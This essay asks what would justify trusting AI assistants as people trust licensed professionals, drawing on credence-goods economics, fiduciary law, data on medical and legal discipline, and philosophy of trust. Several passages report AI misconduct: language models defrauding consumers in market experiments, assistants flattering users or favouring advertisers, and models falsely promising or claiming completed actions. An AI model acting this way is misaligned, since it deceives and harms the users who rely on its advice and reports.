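# Accountability for AI assistants: what would justify trusting them as we trust licensed professionals

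## What trust in a doctor, lawyer or adviser rests on

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers work under licences, legal duties and the threat of lawsuits, largely because the people who consult them cannot judge the advice. Many of those people now ask the same questions of AI assistants, meaning products built on a language model that advise users or act for them. An assistant has no licence and owes its user none of the special duties that a doctor owes a patient. Whether people could still have good reason to trust one depends on what their trust in professionals rests on.

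A patient can observe only the outcome of treatment, which is weak evidence of whether the advice was good or bad. The economist Winand Emons gives two examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997). A patient whose appendix is removed for abdominal pain may feel just as well afterward even if the diagnosis of appendicitis was wrong and the pain would have passed by itself. And a wisdom tooth can start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist missed anything.

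### Services the buyer cannot verify

Buyers can inspect a coat in the shop and judge a restaurant after the meal, but there are some services they cannot judge even afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the name "credence goods" for these services. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), the customer can usually tell whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem but not whether it was necessary. Using one expert for both diagnosis and treatment is cheaper than paying two, but it makes the problem worse because the expert profits from the treatment they recommend.

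The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same difficulty in medicine ten years before it had a name. Patients cannot test a treatment before undergoing it, and serious illness is too rare for them to learn from repeated trials. Both doctor and patient also know that the doctor understands far more about what a treatment will do. Arrow pointed out that none of this would matter if patients could insure against failing to recover, since they would then in effect pay by results. Without such insurance, patients rely on what Arrow called "generalized belief in the ability of the physician".

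That belief leaves room for cheating. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) divides it into undertreatment (a cheap service where the problem needs a thorough one), overtreatment (the reverse) and overcharging (a bill for work that nobody did). Its garage example shows that a partial check tends to shift the fraud to another kind. If the customer pays only when the car runs, the mechanic has to fix it, but can do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work that wasn't done, and the best remaining way to cheat is to replace sound parts.

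Cheating by experts can cause large losses even when consumers expect it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard market game in which each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A cure is worth 10 to the consumer. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures both problems, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. With no rules in force, a purely self-interested expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one. Consumers foresee this, so at a price p they expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − p. They can get 1.6 by staying out of the market, and prices are whole numbers, so they pay at most 3. At that price the consumer expects to gain 2 and the expert keeps 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would create 6, which is the cure's value of 10 minus an average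 treatment cost of 4. Cheating therefore halves the value of the market and leaves every consumer with a big problem uncured.

Real experts behave better than this model predicts, though not reliably well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier than other people, or warier of surgery, so the gap does not measure fraud directly. *Credence goods in the literature*, a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), describes a field experiment that gives more direct evidence. One patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment.

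The review counts all 50 recommendations as fraud, but some of those dentists may have examined the patient badly, and the patient cannot tell which. Careful diagnosis takes effort that the client cannot see, and a client who cannot tell whether an answer is right cannot use it to judge how much effort went into it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave this problem out of their model but stress that they do not think it less important. When clients cannot check a service, providers have an incentive to be careless for much the same reason that they have an incentive to cheat. A remedy for one may not fix the other, because an adviser with no financial interest in the answer can still be lazy.

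### Loyalty and care

The law responds mainly by treating certain advisers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary must by law act in another's interest, and the usual explanation is that it has discretion over that person's affairs. The role has two core duties.

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the client's interests before its own and those of third parties. A financial adviser who steers a client into a poor fund because the fund pays a secret commission breaches this duty. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to act with the competence and diligence that the role calls for. A lawyer who loses a client's claim by forgetting a filing deadline breaches this duty, even if the lawyer is devoted to the client.

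The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) derives the duties of care and loyalty from the principle that an adviser must serve the client's best interest at all times. Under this interpretation, loyalty requires the adviser to either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) give the economic explanation of why a contract is not enough. A patient cannot list in advance everything a surgeon should do in every contingency, and could not monitor whether the surgeon complied. Loyalty and care are broad standards that fill these gaps, and a court can apply them afterwards to conduct that neither side foresaw.

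On the usual account, a fiduciary has discretion over someone else's affairs, as a trustee does when managing a family's money. A doctor who recommends an operation generally has no such discretion, because the patient decides. Yet Laby, in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* (2020), observes that courts often treat doctors, lawyers and investment advisers as fiduciaries when all they do is advise, although the decisions on investment advisers conflict. In Laby's view, the duty rests on trust, which the adviser invites and which leaves the client exposed once given. He does not extend this to everyone who offers advice, and discusses the car mechanic, who also diagnoses before repairing but whom the law does not treat as a fiduciary. His account could cover both an AI assistant that books, buys and signs on a user's behalf and one that only answers questions about a tumour or a tenancy. If discretion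 were essential, the first might still count as a fiduciary, but the second would not.

### Warranted trust

People can strongly trust an adviser without good grounds. Arrow remarked that at some point in the past physicians may not have known much more than their patients. The patients believed that physicians knew more, and this belief was enough for the market to work, but not for the patients' health.

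Warranted trust is trust backed by good evidence that the adviser is loyal and competent, and that someone detects breaches and responds to them. The definition includes breaches because no adviser is perfect. A client can reasonably trust a profession whose members sometimes fail if those failures tend to come to light and have consequences.

Felt trust responds to other things, such as manner, dress and reputation. Arrow thought that doctors avoid looking like profit-seekers because this signals good intentions to patients. Such a signal is informative only if it is hard to fake, and an AI assistant can easily produce a warm and confident tone. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, worries that conversational assistants present themselves like trusted advisers while flattering users and overstating their certainty. A user deciding whether to follow an assistant's advice needs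 the same evidence whether people can trust software in the full sense or, as some philosophers would say, can only rely on it.

### The parts of the professional system

A client rarely investigates a doctor or lawyer personally. Institutions do it on the client's behalf, and in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* the legal scholar Claudia Haupt treats them as a single framework whose purpose is to secure good advice. Its working parts are these:

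- An entry examination and a period of supervised practice test competence before anyone may work alone.
- Conduct rules turn loyalty and care into specific instructions, for example on when a lawyer must refuse a client because of a conflict.
- Complaints from clients or colleagues start an investigation, in which a professional body or public agency establishes what happened.
- Discipline follows if the complaint holds up, and can run from a reprimand to suspension or loss of the licence.
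- Malpractice law lets a harmed client sue a professional who fell below the profession's standard of care, and the professional's insurance means that there is usually money to pay the claim.
- Confidentiality forbids the professional to pass on what the client reveals, so that the client can afford to reveal what the adviser needs to know.

Arrow distinguished three options for a society: licensing, which shuts unqualified people out of an occupation; certification, which labels the qualified and lets buyers choose; and doing nothing. He thought the decision should depend on how hard it is for consumers to choose unaided and how serious a mistake would be for them. He conceded in a footnote that entry controls guarantee training but cannot guarantee good performance as medicine changes. Later checks have to catch the problems that the entry examination cannot, and they do so unevenly.

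### What an AI assistant is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Repeating the procedure many times produces an answer. The company that trains the model, called the developer, sets the weights in stages. It first has the model predict enormous quantities of existing text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. It then gives the model questions and tasks, has people, other models or automatic checks score the responses, and adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

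Developers can write down the conduct they want and train a model towards it, but the model's weights do not contain a rulebook that anyone could read. The model's conduct depends heavily on which answers earned high scores in training. If the people scoring prefer answers that agree with them, training tends to produce a model that agrees with its users. Developers who want loyal and careful advice have to reward it, which requires someone who can recognise it, and the patient with the appendix had the same difficulty in recognising good advice.

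The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users. It may be the developer, or a bank, clinic or software firm that pays for access to the developer's model. The deployer typically adds written instructions, which the model processes along with the user's question but the user usually does not see. It may also connect the assistant to medical records, a shop or a payment system. The same model can therefore give cautious debt advice in one product and promote the deployer's own loans in another.

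Erlei's experiments give some idea of how much instructions matter. When language models played the experts in the market game, they consistently tried to defraud consumers, and no transaction between AI consumers and AI experts succeeded unless a liability rule forced the expert to solve the problem. Writing concern for others into the models' objective reduced the fraud. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Many chose one that favoured the common good over their own profit. The market worked very well when consumers could see this choice, but the gains vanished when they could not. These were single-round games with abstract payoffs, unlike a conversation about chest pain, but a user who cannot see a deployer's instructions is in the same position as the consumers who could not see the experts' choice.

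An assistant that only advises lacks a surgeon's financial incentive to recommend an operation. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies to remove a similar incentive. The incentive returns when the assistant's deployer earns money from what the user does next. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in India in which life insurance agents, who lived on commissions, recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. Erickson notes that an assistant today could favour an advertiser over the user without the user's knowledge, because no fiduciary duty applies to it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) pointed out this gap in *AI loyalty*, when the assistants in question were Siri and Alexa.

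An AI model differs most from a human adviser in how many people it can advise at once. A doctor sees one patient at a time, but a model's weights are a file, and a company can run many copies simultaneously, each talking to a different user. A flaw that would harm only one doctor's patients can therefore reach everyone who asks the model a similar question, and so can a correction. A second opinion from another doctor costs money, but it protects patients because that doctor has different training and habits. Asking another copy of the same model is nearly free, but that copy repeats any errors in the weights.

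People already use AI assistants for serious matters. Erlei cites 2024 consumer reports by the budgeting app Cleo and the credit bureau Experian, in which between 62% and 74% of younger American adults (millennials and Generation Z) used generative AI to manage their finances. Both companies sell services in that market, and managing finances can mean anything from drafting a budget to choosing a pension, so the figures are better evidence of how common the habit is than of how much people risk on it. Erlei also says that people widely use language models for health advice, and mentions court cases in which people relied on AI-generated material to their detriment.

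For those users' trust to be warranted, AI models would need some counterpart to the examination, the conduct rules, the investigator, the disciplinary body, the malpractice suit and the promise of confidentiality. The open questions are which of these anyone can build for AI models, and whether the developer, the deployer, a profession, an insurer or the state should build them.

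## How well discipline and malpractice law work in the professions

The professional system is worth copying for AI models only as far as it works. Discipline and malpractice suits should remove bad practitioners and compensate the people they harmed. They should also discourage breaches of duty, which matters most to clients who would never learn that an adviser had failed them.

### When enforcement deters

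Suppose that an adviser can gain b by breaching a duty, perhaps by taking a secret commission or by skipping an hour of checking. Let p be the chance that someone detects the breach and a sanction follows, and let S be the cost of that sanction to the adviser. If the adviser cares only about the expected payoff, enforcement deters the breach only when

b < p × S

If the chance of sanction (p) is 0.05 and the penalty (S) is $100,000, the expected penalty is $5,000. An adviser who weighs only the gain against the expected penalty would therefore take a secret commission of $6,000. Deterring a $20,000 breach would require either a $400,000 penalty or a 20% chance of sanction. A professional has limited money and only one licence to lose, so harsher penalties cannot always make up for a low chance of detection.

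The chance p that a breach leads to a sanction can easily be small, because several things have to happen first. If one client in five recognises a breach, half of those clients complain, and half of the complaints end in a sanction, p is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. Recognition is the hardest step, because clients who cannot judge a service see no reason to complain about it.

### How often medical boards act

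In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can suspend or revoke the licence. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts how often they do so. The boards took 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 physicians a year, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. That is about 1,245 actions a year across the country.

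The figures come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national register to which boards must report disciplinary actions. Oshel and Steinbrook counted an action as serious if it clearly affected the doctor's ability to practise, such as a revocation, suspension or restriction. They left out reprimands, and they left out probation because they considered most of its conditions unenforceable. They averaged the yearly number of serious actions over the three years and divided it by the number of doctors each board licensed. The ranking omits boards with fewer than 5,000 licensees, where one or two cases could change the rate substantially.

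Ohio had the highest rate of serious actions, 1.82, and Indiana the lowest, 0.17. The states are neighbours, and there is no good reason to think Ohio's doctors behave eleven times worse. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since Indiana's board took 16 serious actions in three years and would have taken about 175 at Ohio's rate. Doctors who commit the same breach are probably much more likely to be disciplined in Ohio. Pennsylvania's board for M.D.s, which licenses almost 56,000 doctors, took 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, which also suggests that the boards cause much of the variation.

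Smaller gaps in the ranking are less informative, because a board looks lax by this measure if it prefers probation to suspension or if most of its licensees work in another state. The ranking also does not establish that patients are safer in Ohio, or what the right rate would be. Oshel and Steinbrook concede that even Kentucky's 2017–2019 rate of 2.29 might not be enough to protect the public.

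A better sign of what boards miss is how they treat doctors others have already flagged. By the end of 2023, 9,837 physicians had five or more malpractice payments on record since 1990, a worse history than well over 99% of their colleagues. Three-quarters of them had never faced any board action. Five payments do not prove incompetence, because a surgeon in a risky specialty may accumulate them over a long career. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* also points out that some payments follow invalid claims. Stronger evidence comes from the 933 doctors whom peers in hospitals and similar organisations had judged to be an immediate threat to health or safety. Only 54% of them had ever faced action against their licence.

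A medical board can pay $2.50 per doctor per year to have the data bank send it each new report about a licensee within 24 hours. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in this service, and seven state boards neither enrolled any doctors nor looked any up in the data bank.

### A complaint against a lawyer

Lawyers' discipline has more staff and procedure, at least in Massachusetts. A client there who thinks a lawyer has mishandled a case starts with an intake office, which screens complaints and settles minor ones. The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026), an article from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, reports that the office processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% of them, roughly 190, for formal investigation.

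Many complaints do not allege anything that would justify suspending a lawyer. In Mississippi, 23% of the 516 complaints in 2024–2025 concerned communication, and the state official who runs intake often finds that clients did not understand what their lawyer had told them.

If a complaint passes intake, the lawyer usually gets a chance to explain. In Massachusetts, the Office of Bar Counsel investigates. If the violation is minor and the lawyer has a clean record, the office may offer a diversion programme, in which the lawyer avoids formal discipline by completing a course or getting other help. If it finds evidence of misconduct that merits discipline, it files charges with a separate body, the Board of Bar Overseers. The board appoints a committee of two lawyers and one layperson to hear witnesses, and the public can watch the hearing online. Appeals are possible at every stage, and the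 state's highest court supervises the system.

In Massachusetts, the sanction for a lawyer's neglect or incompetence depends largely on the harm it caused. *The Massachusetts Bar Discipline System Turns 50* (Kluft, 2024) describes the guidelines, which date from 1997. A lawyer whose neglect harmed nobody generally receives a private admonition, and one who harmed a client receives a public reprimand. Suspension is reserved for cases that combine harm with a pattern of neglect or another aggravating factor. Lawyers can also be disciplined for excessive fees. The court publicly reprimanded a lawyer who did competent work on a drunk-driving case but billed more than $50,000 for it. He had never litigated one before and charged the client for the time he spent learning the field.

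Few complaints against lawyers lead to discipline. Massachusetts disciplined 118 lawyers in fiscal year 2017, 25 of them privately, according to the state Office of Bar Counsel's *Bar Counsel’s Report to the Supreme Judicial Court*. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Publishes 2024 Digital Annual Report* lists 18,156 complaints in a fiscal year, some of them about people practising law without a licence, and 186 disciplined attorneys. In 2018, disciplinary agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints, and 2,872 lawyers, about 0.23% of those practising, received public discipline. These are American Bar Association figures, summarised in the insurer Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*.

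None of these ratios is an estimate of p, because they are based on complaints. Many complaints have no merit, and many breaches never lead to a complaint. Budgets are a rough measure of each state's effort. In the ABA's 2023 survey of discipline systems, which not every state answered, annual spending ranged from more than $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to less than $100 in Ohio and South Dakota. Ohio has the strictest of the ranked medical boards but spends little on disciplining lawyers, so a state that is strict with one profession may not be strict with another.

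Discipline short of disbarment also affects which clients a lawyer serves next. *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market* (Rozema, 2024) matched employment data for 672,000 lawyers in 2012 and 2020 to public disciplinary records going back to 1990. Disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar lawyers with no record to end up in firms with limited oversight and in practice areas with unsophisticated clients. ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*, which covers an earlier version of the study, gives criminal and family law as examples of these practice areas. It also reports that solo practitioners made up 30% of the profession but received 56% of the public discipline, and that half of the disciplined lawyers who were not disbarred offended again.

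Rozema's evidence on the cause is only suggestive, but it indicates that firms worry about their reputation and see a sanction as a sign of what kind of lawyer someone is. Whatever the cause, the lawyer moves away from colleagues who might notice a mistake and towards clients who probably will not. The sanction hurts the lawyer, but it may lower p for the next breach.

### What malpractice suits change

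A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below professional standards and thereby caused an injury that a court can compensate. Most doctors face such a claim at some point. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a 2026 review, reports that up to 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties and 99% in high-risk ones have faced at least one by age 65.

Even so, only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue, according to a 2015 article by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. One in six meritorious claims then brings no payment, so about 1.7% of negligent injuries lead to one. An insurer usually pays, and a doctor's premium typically does not depend on that doctor's own claims record. In purely financial terms, p × S is therefore close to zero for an individual doctor.

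A claim is still unpleasant for the doctor. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 physicians with recent claims, in which 56% experienced significant psychological reactions. Afterwards, 36% reported ordering more tests and 22% reported avoiding certain patients, which was not always good for patients. Economists call such behaviour defensive medicine when it is meant to avoid lawsuits and does not benefit the patient.

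Researchers have tested whether the threat of suits improves care by studying what happens when it weakens. Many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which limits what a doctor's side can lose. If potential damages make doctors careful, care should get worse in states that adopt a cap, relative to states that do not over the same years.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospital records from Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, with records from 26 states that did not. Jotwell reports that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps, but deaths did not rise noticeably. Zabinski and Black concluded that doctors and hospitals made more mistakes, but that the additional ones were usually not serious enough to kill. They acknowledged that some other change in those five states might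 have caused the increase.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) estimates that liability plays at most a modest role in raising the quality of care. The estimate is based on the effects of caps on damages and similar reforms, using hospital discharge surveys from 1979 to 2005 and population health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Their explanation is that the law mostly holds doctors to the customs of their own profession, so a doctor who does what other doctors do is fairly safe and has little legal reason to do better. Doctors seemed to respond more strongly when the clinical standard itself changed.

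In the most recent review of this research, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assembled more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering damages do not generally lead to worse outcomes for patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower liability, funded the work. The review does include unfavourable results, including those of two studies, one by Zabinski and Black, that found caps increased deaths from medical or surgical complications.

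The studies may disagree for several reasons. Many measure only deaths, which are easy to count but would miss the non-fatal injuries that Zabinski and Black recorded. Some cover only the years right after a cap, whereas Zabinski and Black found that care declined gradually. Their own measure is limited too, because it relies on hospital billing records, which miss many preventable injuries. A study that finds no effect may also have been too imprecise to detect one. Courtemanche and Garuccio stress this problem and do not treat every such result as proof that caps are harmless.

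A cap is also a weak test of malpractice law as a whole, because it leaves doctors open to suits and trims only the largest awards, which rarely came out of the doctor's own pocket. A tougher clinical standard changes what counts as negligence for every patient. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that in Frakes and Jena's study, tougher standards reduced preventable complications where care had been poor and had no detectable effect where it was already good. That pattern fits a law that improves the worst practitioners' care towards the average and does little for the rest.

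The closest test of having no liability comes from the American military, where doctors who treat active-duty patients on a base are immune from malpractice suits. In studies by Frakes and Gruber that Courtemanche and Garuccio summarise, immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and spending on hospital care, and had no detectable effect on birth outcomes. Military doctors still answer to superiors, so these results do not show that patients would be equally safe if doctors were accountable to no one. But they make it hard to argue that doctors are careful mainly because they fear lawsuits.

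### Licensing and the people who run it

The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is thinner, and the most useful studies concern lawyers. In the 1980s four American states ended bar exam exemptions for graduates of certain law schools. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) used these changes to compare lawyers who had passed the exam with those who had been exempt. Both groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences then appeared, and after twenty years they were larger but still modest. If the exam screened out incompetent beginners, the difference should have been largest at the start.

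*Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) gives more support to exams. Some states waive the bar exam for experienced lawyers from elsewhere, and these waivers increased the number of experienced lawyers getting a new licence by 38%. The additional lawyers were disciplined more often and tended to come from less selective law schools. An exam may therefore keep out some lawyers who are more likely to misbehave, even if passing it makes nobody a better lawyer. Both studies measure quality by discipline, which misses most bad work, and neither compares a licensed profession with an unlicensed one.

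How well discipline works also depends on who enforces the licence. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth argues in *The Licensing Racket* that licensing boards do this badly. She says they make it needlessly hard to enter an occupation and then fail to deal firmly with people already in it. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, she attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. Her earlier study *Foxes at the Henhouse* examined the legal membership rules of all 1,790 licensing boards in the United States and found that members of the regulated profession controlled nearly all of them.

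Self-interest is only part of her explanation. Board members have to represent their own practice, their fellow professionals and the public at once, and even well-meaning people do this poorly. Most are also volunteers with another job. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (2025) points out that doctors on medical boards decide what are in effect legal cases, usually with no experience in adjudication or regulation. The article compares American boards with the British system, which requires more legal expertise, gives decision-makers more guidance and involves more people from outside the profession. It finds that British outcomes are "more appropriately harsh". Which sanctions are appropriate is a matter of judgement, however, and harsher sanctions do not by themselves prove that patients are safer.

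Massachusetts has fixed some of these faults for lawyers. Before 1974, local bar associations dominated lawyer discipline in much of the country, usually working in secret and without professional staff. A 1970 ABA report called the situation "scandalous". Massachusetts now has full-time investigators, and laypeople sit on the board and the hearing committees. Disciplinary institutions can be designed better, but they still depend on somebody noticing the breach and complaining.

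Allensworth would keep licensing for doctors and lawyers. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Licensing Racket* notes that she accepts that licensing makes sense where a job is dangerous and requires professional judgement. Defenders of the professions can also argue that discipline was never meant to be the main safeguard. Medical and law schools select their students and train them for years. Colleagues notice poor work, practitioners with bad reputations get fewer referrals, and most doctors do not want to hurt their patients.

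The deterrence condition can include this reply. Let c be the dollar equivalent of the harm a breach does to the adviser apart from formal sanctions, including guilt and the contempt of colleagues. The adviser refrains whenever b < p × S + c. With p × S at $5,000 and c at $50,000, the adviser turns down the $6,000 commission without thinking about the regulator.

Some evidence suggests that c is large. The military doctors whom nobody could sue delivered babies about as safely as other doctors, as far as the researchers could tell. Most of the Swiss dentists in the field experiment rightly recommended no treatment, although they had little reason to fear detection. Peers also act where licensing boards do not. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days, and boards had never acted against almost half of them.

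But c varies between people, and clients cannot see it. Some of the dentists did recommend treatment. A lawyer who goes into solo practice after being disciplined no longer has colleagues scrutinizing their work every day, and a client in a divorce or criminal case may never hear about the sanction. Formal enforcement exists mainly for practitioners whose c is low, and the record on repeat offenders and on doctors with many malpractice payments suggests that it often fails with them.

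A promise of "professional-grade" accountability for an AI assistant is therefore ambiguous. If it means enforcement as good as the professions have, an AI company could keep it while most breaches went unpunished. If it means that users can rely on the advice about as safely as patients rely on most doctors, it is much harder to keep, because something has to take the place of c. Training may give a model dispositions that serve this purpose, and the people who run an AI company have consciences and a reputation to lose. But the company also decides for all its users at once, which makes b far larger than for any single professional. Steering that earns $1 from each of ten million users is worth $10 million, and if p is 0.05, enforcement alone would deter it only with a sanction of more than $200 million.

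## Who can owe the duties: the model or the companies behind it

If a doctor recommends an operation to earn the fee, the patient can say who broke a duty. When an AI assistant gives disloyal advice, the fault could lie with the model, its developer or its deployer. Legal scholars have mostly argued about the companies, while philosophers have mostly asked whether anyone can trust an AI system at all.

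### Trust and reliance

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. The philosopher Annette Baier remarked in 1986 that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses her example to separate trust from reliance, which only means acting on the assumption that someone or something will do a thing. Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's "good will toward one" rather than on their dependable habits, in a passage that *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes.

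Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was objecting to a European Commission expert group, which wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. On his analysis, trusting someone involves confidence that they will do what they are trusted to do, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability if they fail. AI can meet these conditions. But trust also leaves room for betrayal, and it includes a belief that the other party will act out of goodwill or because they recognise that they ought to. Ryan thinks AI can have neither motive. Goodwill requires caring, and a system without feelings cannot care about anything. Acting because one ought to requires being an agent that others can hold responsible and blame, which he denies AI is.

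One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but if they know his reasons they do not trust him. Much professional regulation also relies on fear of sanctions. Warranted trust requires evidence of loyalty, competence and enforcement, but it does not require knowing an adviser's inner motives. Ryan's argument therefore leaves open whether users can have good grounds for following an assistant's advice.

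His practical worry is harder to dismiss. He argues that calling an AI system trustworthy takes responsibility away from those who develop and use it. He doesn't object to trusting the companies. In his example, eBay users rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud.

### Commitments made by design

The best reply to Ryan is that goodwill is too human a requirement. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that learning it has no feelings would not settle the question. They first consider the account of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who dropped the requirement of a good motive. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's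 *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the idea with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Colleagues may come to rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust in Hawley's sense because nobody has promised them any.

A program might have obligations because of its design. A cancer-detection system, for example, is supposed to find tumours because its designers built it to do so. Simion and Kelp object that if the designers left out the ability to recognise the simplest tumours, the system would still do everything its design called for and would count as fully trustworthy. They therefore add a second source of obligations, the function that explains why a kind of thing exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Similarly, cancer-detection systems exist as a kind because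 they find tumours, so a system that misses simple ones fails an obligation even if it works as designed. Where the two sources conflict, the function that explains the kind's existence takes precedence.

This works well for tumour detectors, where everyone agrees on what success is. General-purpose AI assistants are a less clear case. They continue to exist commercially because people keep using them, but people may do so because the advice is good or because the assistant agrees with them. If flattery is part of the explanation, Simion and Kelp need another reason to say that an assistant's function is to advise well and not to please. They could answer that only real benefits count, but then somebody has to judge what benefits the user, which is often hard.

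Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations in the sense that matters. Other works change the meaning of "trust". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately uses the word more broadly than most philosophers do, and *Keep Trusting* proposes that trust in AI and trust between people are distinct notions with a shared core.

In practice, the commitment view faces the problem that AI assistants can make promises they cannot keep. An assistant that replies "I will remind you tomorrow" appears to make a commitment, but many assistants run only when the user writes to them, so no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind, such as to remember an allergy for next time or have someone call back about a charge. The experiment varied whether the assistant had a scheduler, a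 memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) falsely promised or claimed to have done something in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also labelled the responses, including its own.

Better models evidently make fewer impossible promises, but every model sometimes promised something it had the tools to do and then did not use them. Telling the small models plainly what they could not do cut their failures nearly in half when the request was impossible, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. Whether a promise is possible depends on the tools the deployer has connected, which the deployer can check before any user sees the product. The deployer is also the one who can make sure that someone or something keeps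 the promises the model makes.

This is a reason to look for the commitment in the company. Hawley also doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to organisations, partly because resentment towards an organisation may really be resentment towards some of its members or towards wider social structures. Many people were angry with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but a company cannot feel the pain it has caused, and some philosophers think such anger makes sense only towards someone who can. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts much of this but still defends trust in organisations. On his account, to trust a party is to rely on it because one thinks well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them. It would be odd to say that a corrupt politician trusts weak courts when he relies on them to leave him alone.

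Companies meet this test much more clearly than models do. A company doesn't need feelings to sign a contract, assign staff to carry it out, and appear in court if it fails to do so. If trust requires goodwill, companies may fail along with models, and only individual employees would qualify. That would help users little, because the employees who shape an assistant's advice are usually strangers who owe the user nothing personally.

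### Duties that come from control and reliance

Fiduciary law has long imposed duties on people who never expressly accepted them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, builds on this to argue that developers already stand in a fiduciary relationship with many of their users. His argument has five steps:

1. Developers have continuing discretion over matters that are central to users' welfare, such as their mental health, their decisions and their time, because they control an assistant's training, memory and persona.
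2. Users cannot protect themselves against bad uses of this discretion, since they cannot see the training data, the tests or the reasons for a change.
3. Users come to depend on the developer as they share information, adjust the assistant to their needs and grow used to it.
4. By designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, the developer undertakes to act in the user's interest.
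5. A party that undertakes to act in another's interest, and on whom the other reasonably relies, is a fiduciary.

The undertaking is essential because discretion over someone's welfare does not by itself make one a fiduciary. Employers have such discretion over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. Lange, citing fiduciary doctrine, holds that the undertaking binds even if the terms of service disclaim it. He derives four duties from it: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Good faith limits the purposes for which a developer may revise the assistant, and candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes.

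Lange's version of loyalty is strict. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from has breached her duty even if the venture does well, because the conflict of interest is itself the wrong. Lange applies this to developers who train an assistant partly to keep users engaged. If a developer noticed that the assistant flatters people and corrected it, the answers would improve, but the developer would still profit from engagement and control the training, so it would make its next decision under the same conflict.

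The fourth step is the weakest. Many salespeople are attentive and express concern without undertaking to put the customer first, and customers generally know this. Lange offers three signs of a real undertaking: what the assistant is built for, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long the company expects people to use it. He thinks a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information. But these signs suit long-term use of a companion app better than a question asked in an emergency. A person who asks one question about chest pain has disclosed little and may never come back, yet may depend on the answer more than a daily user does.

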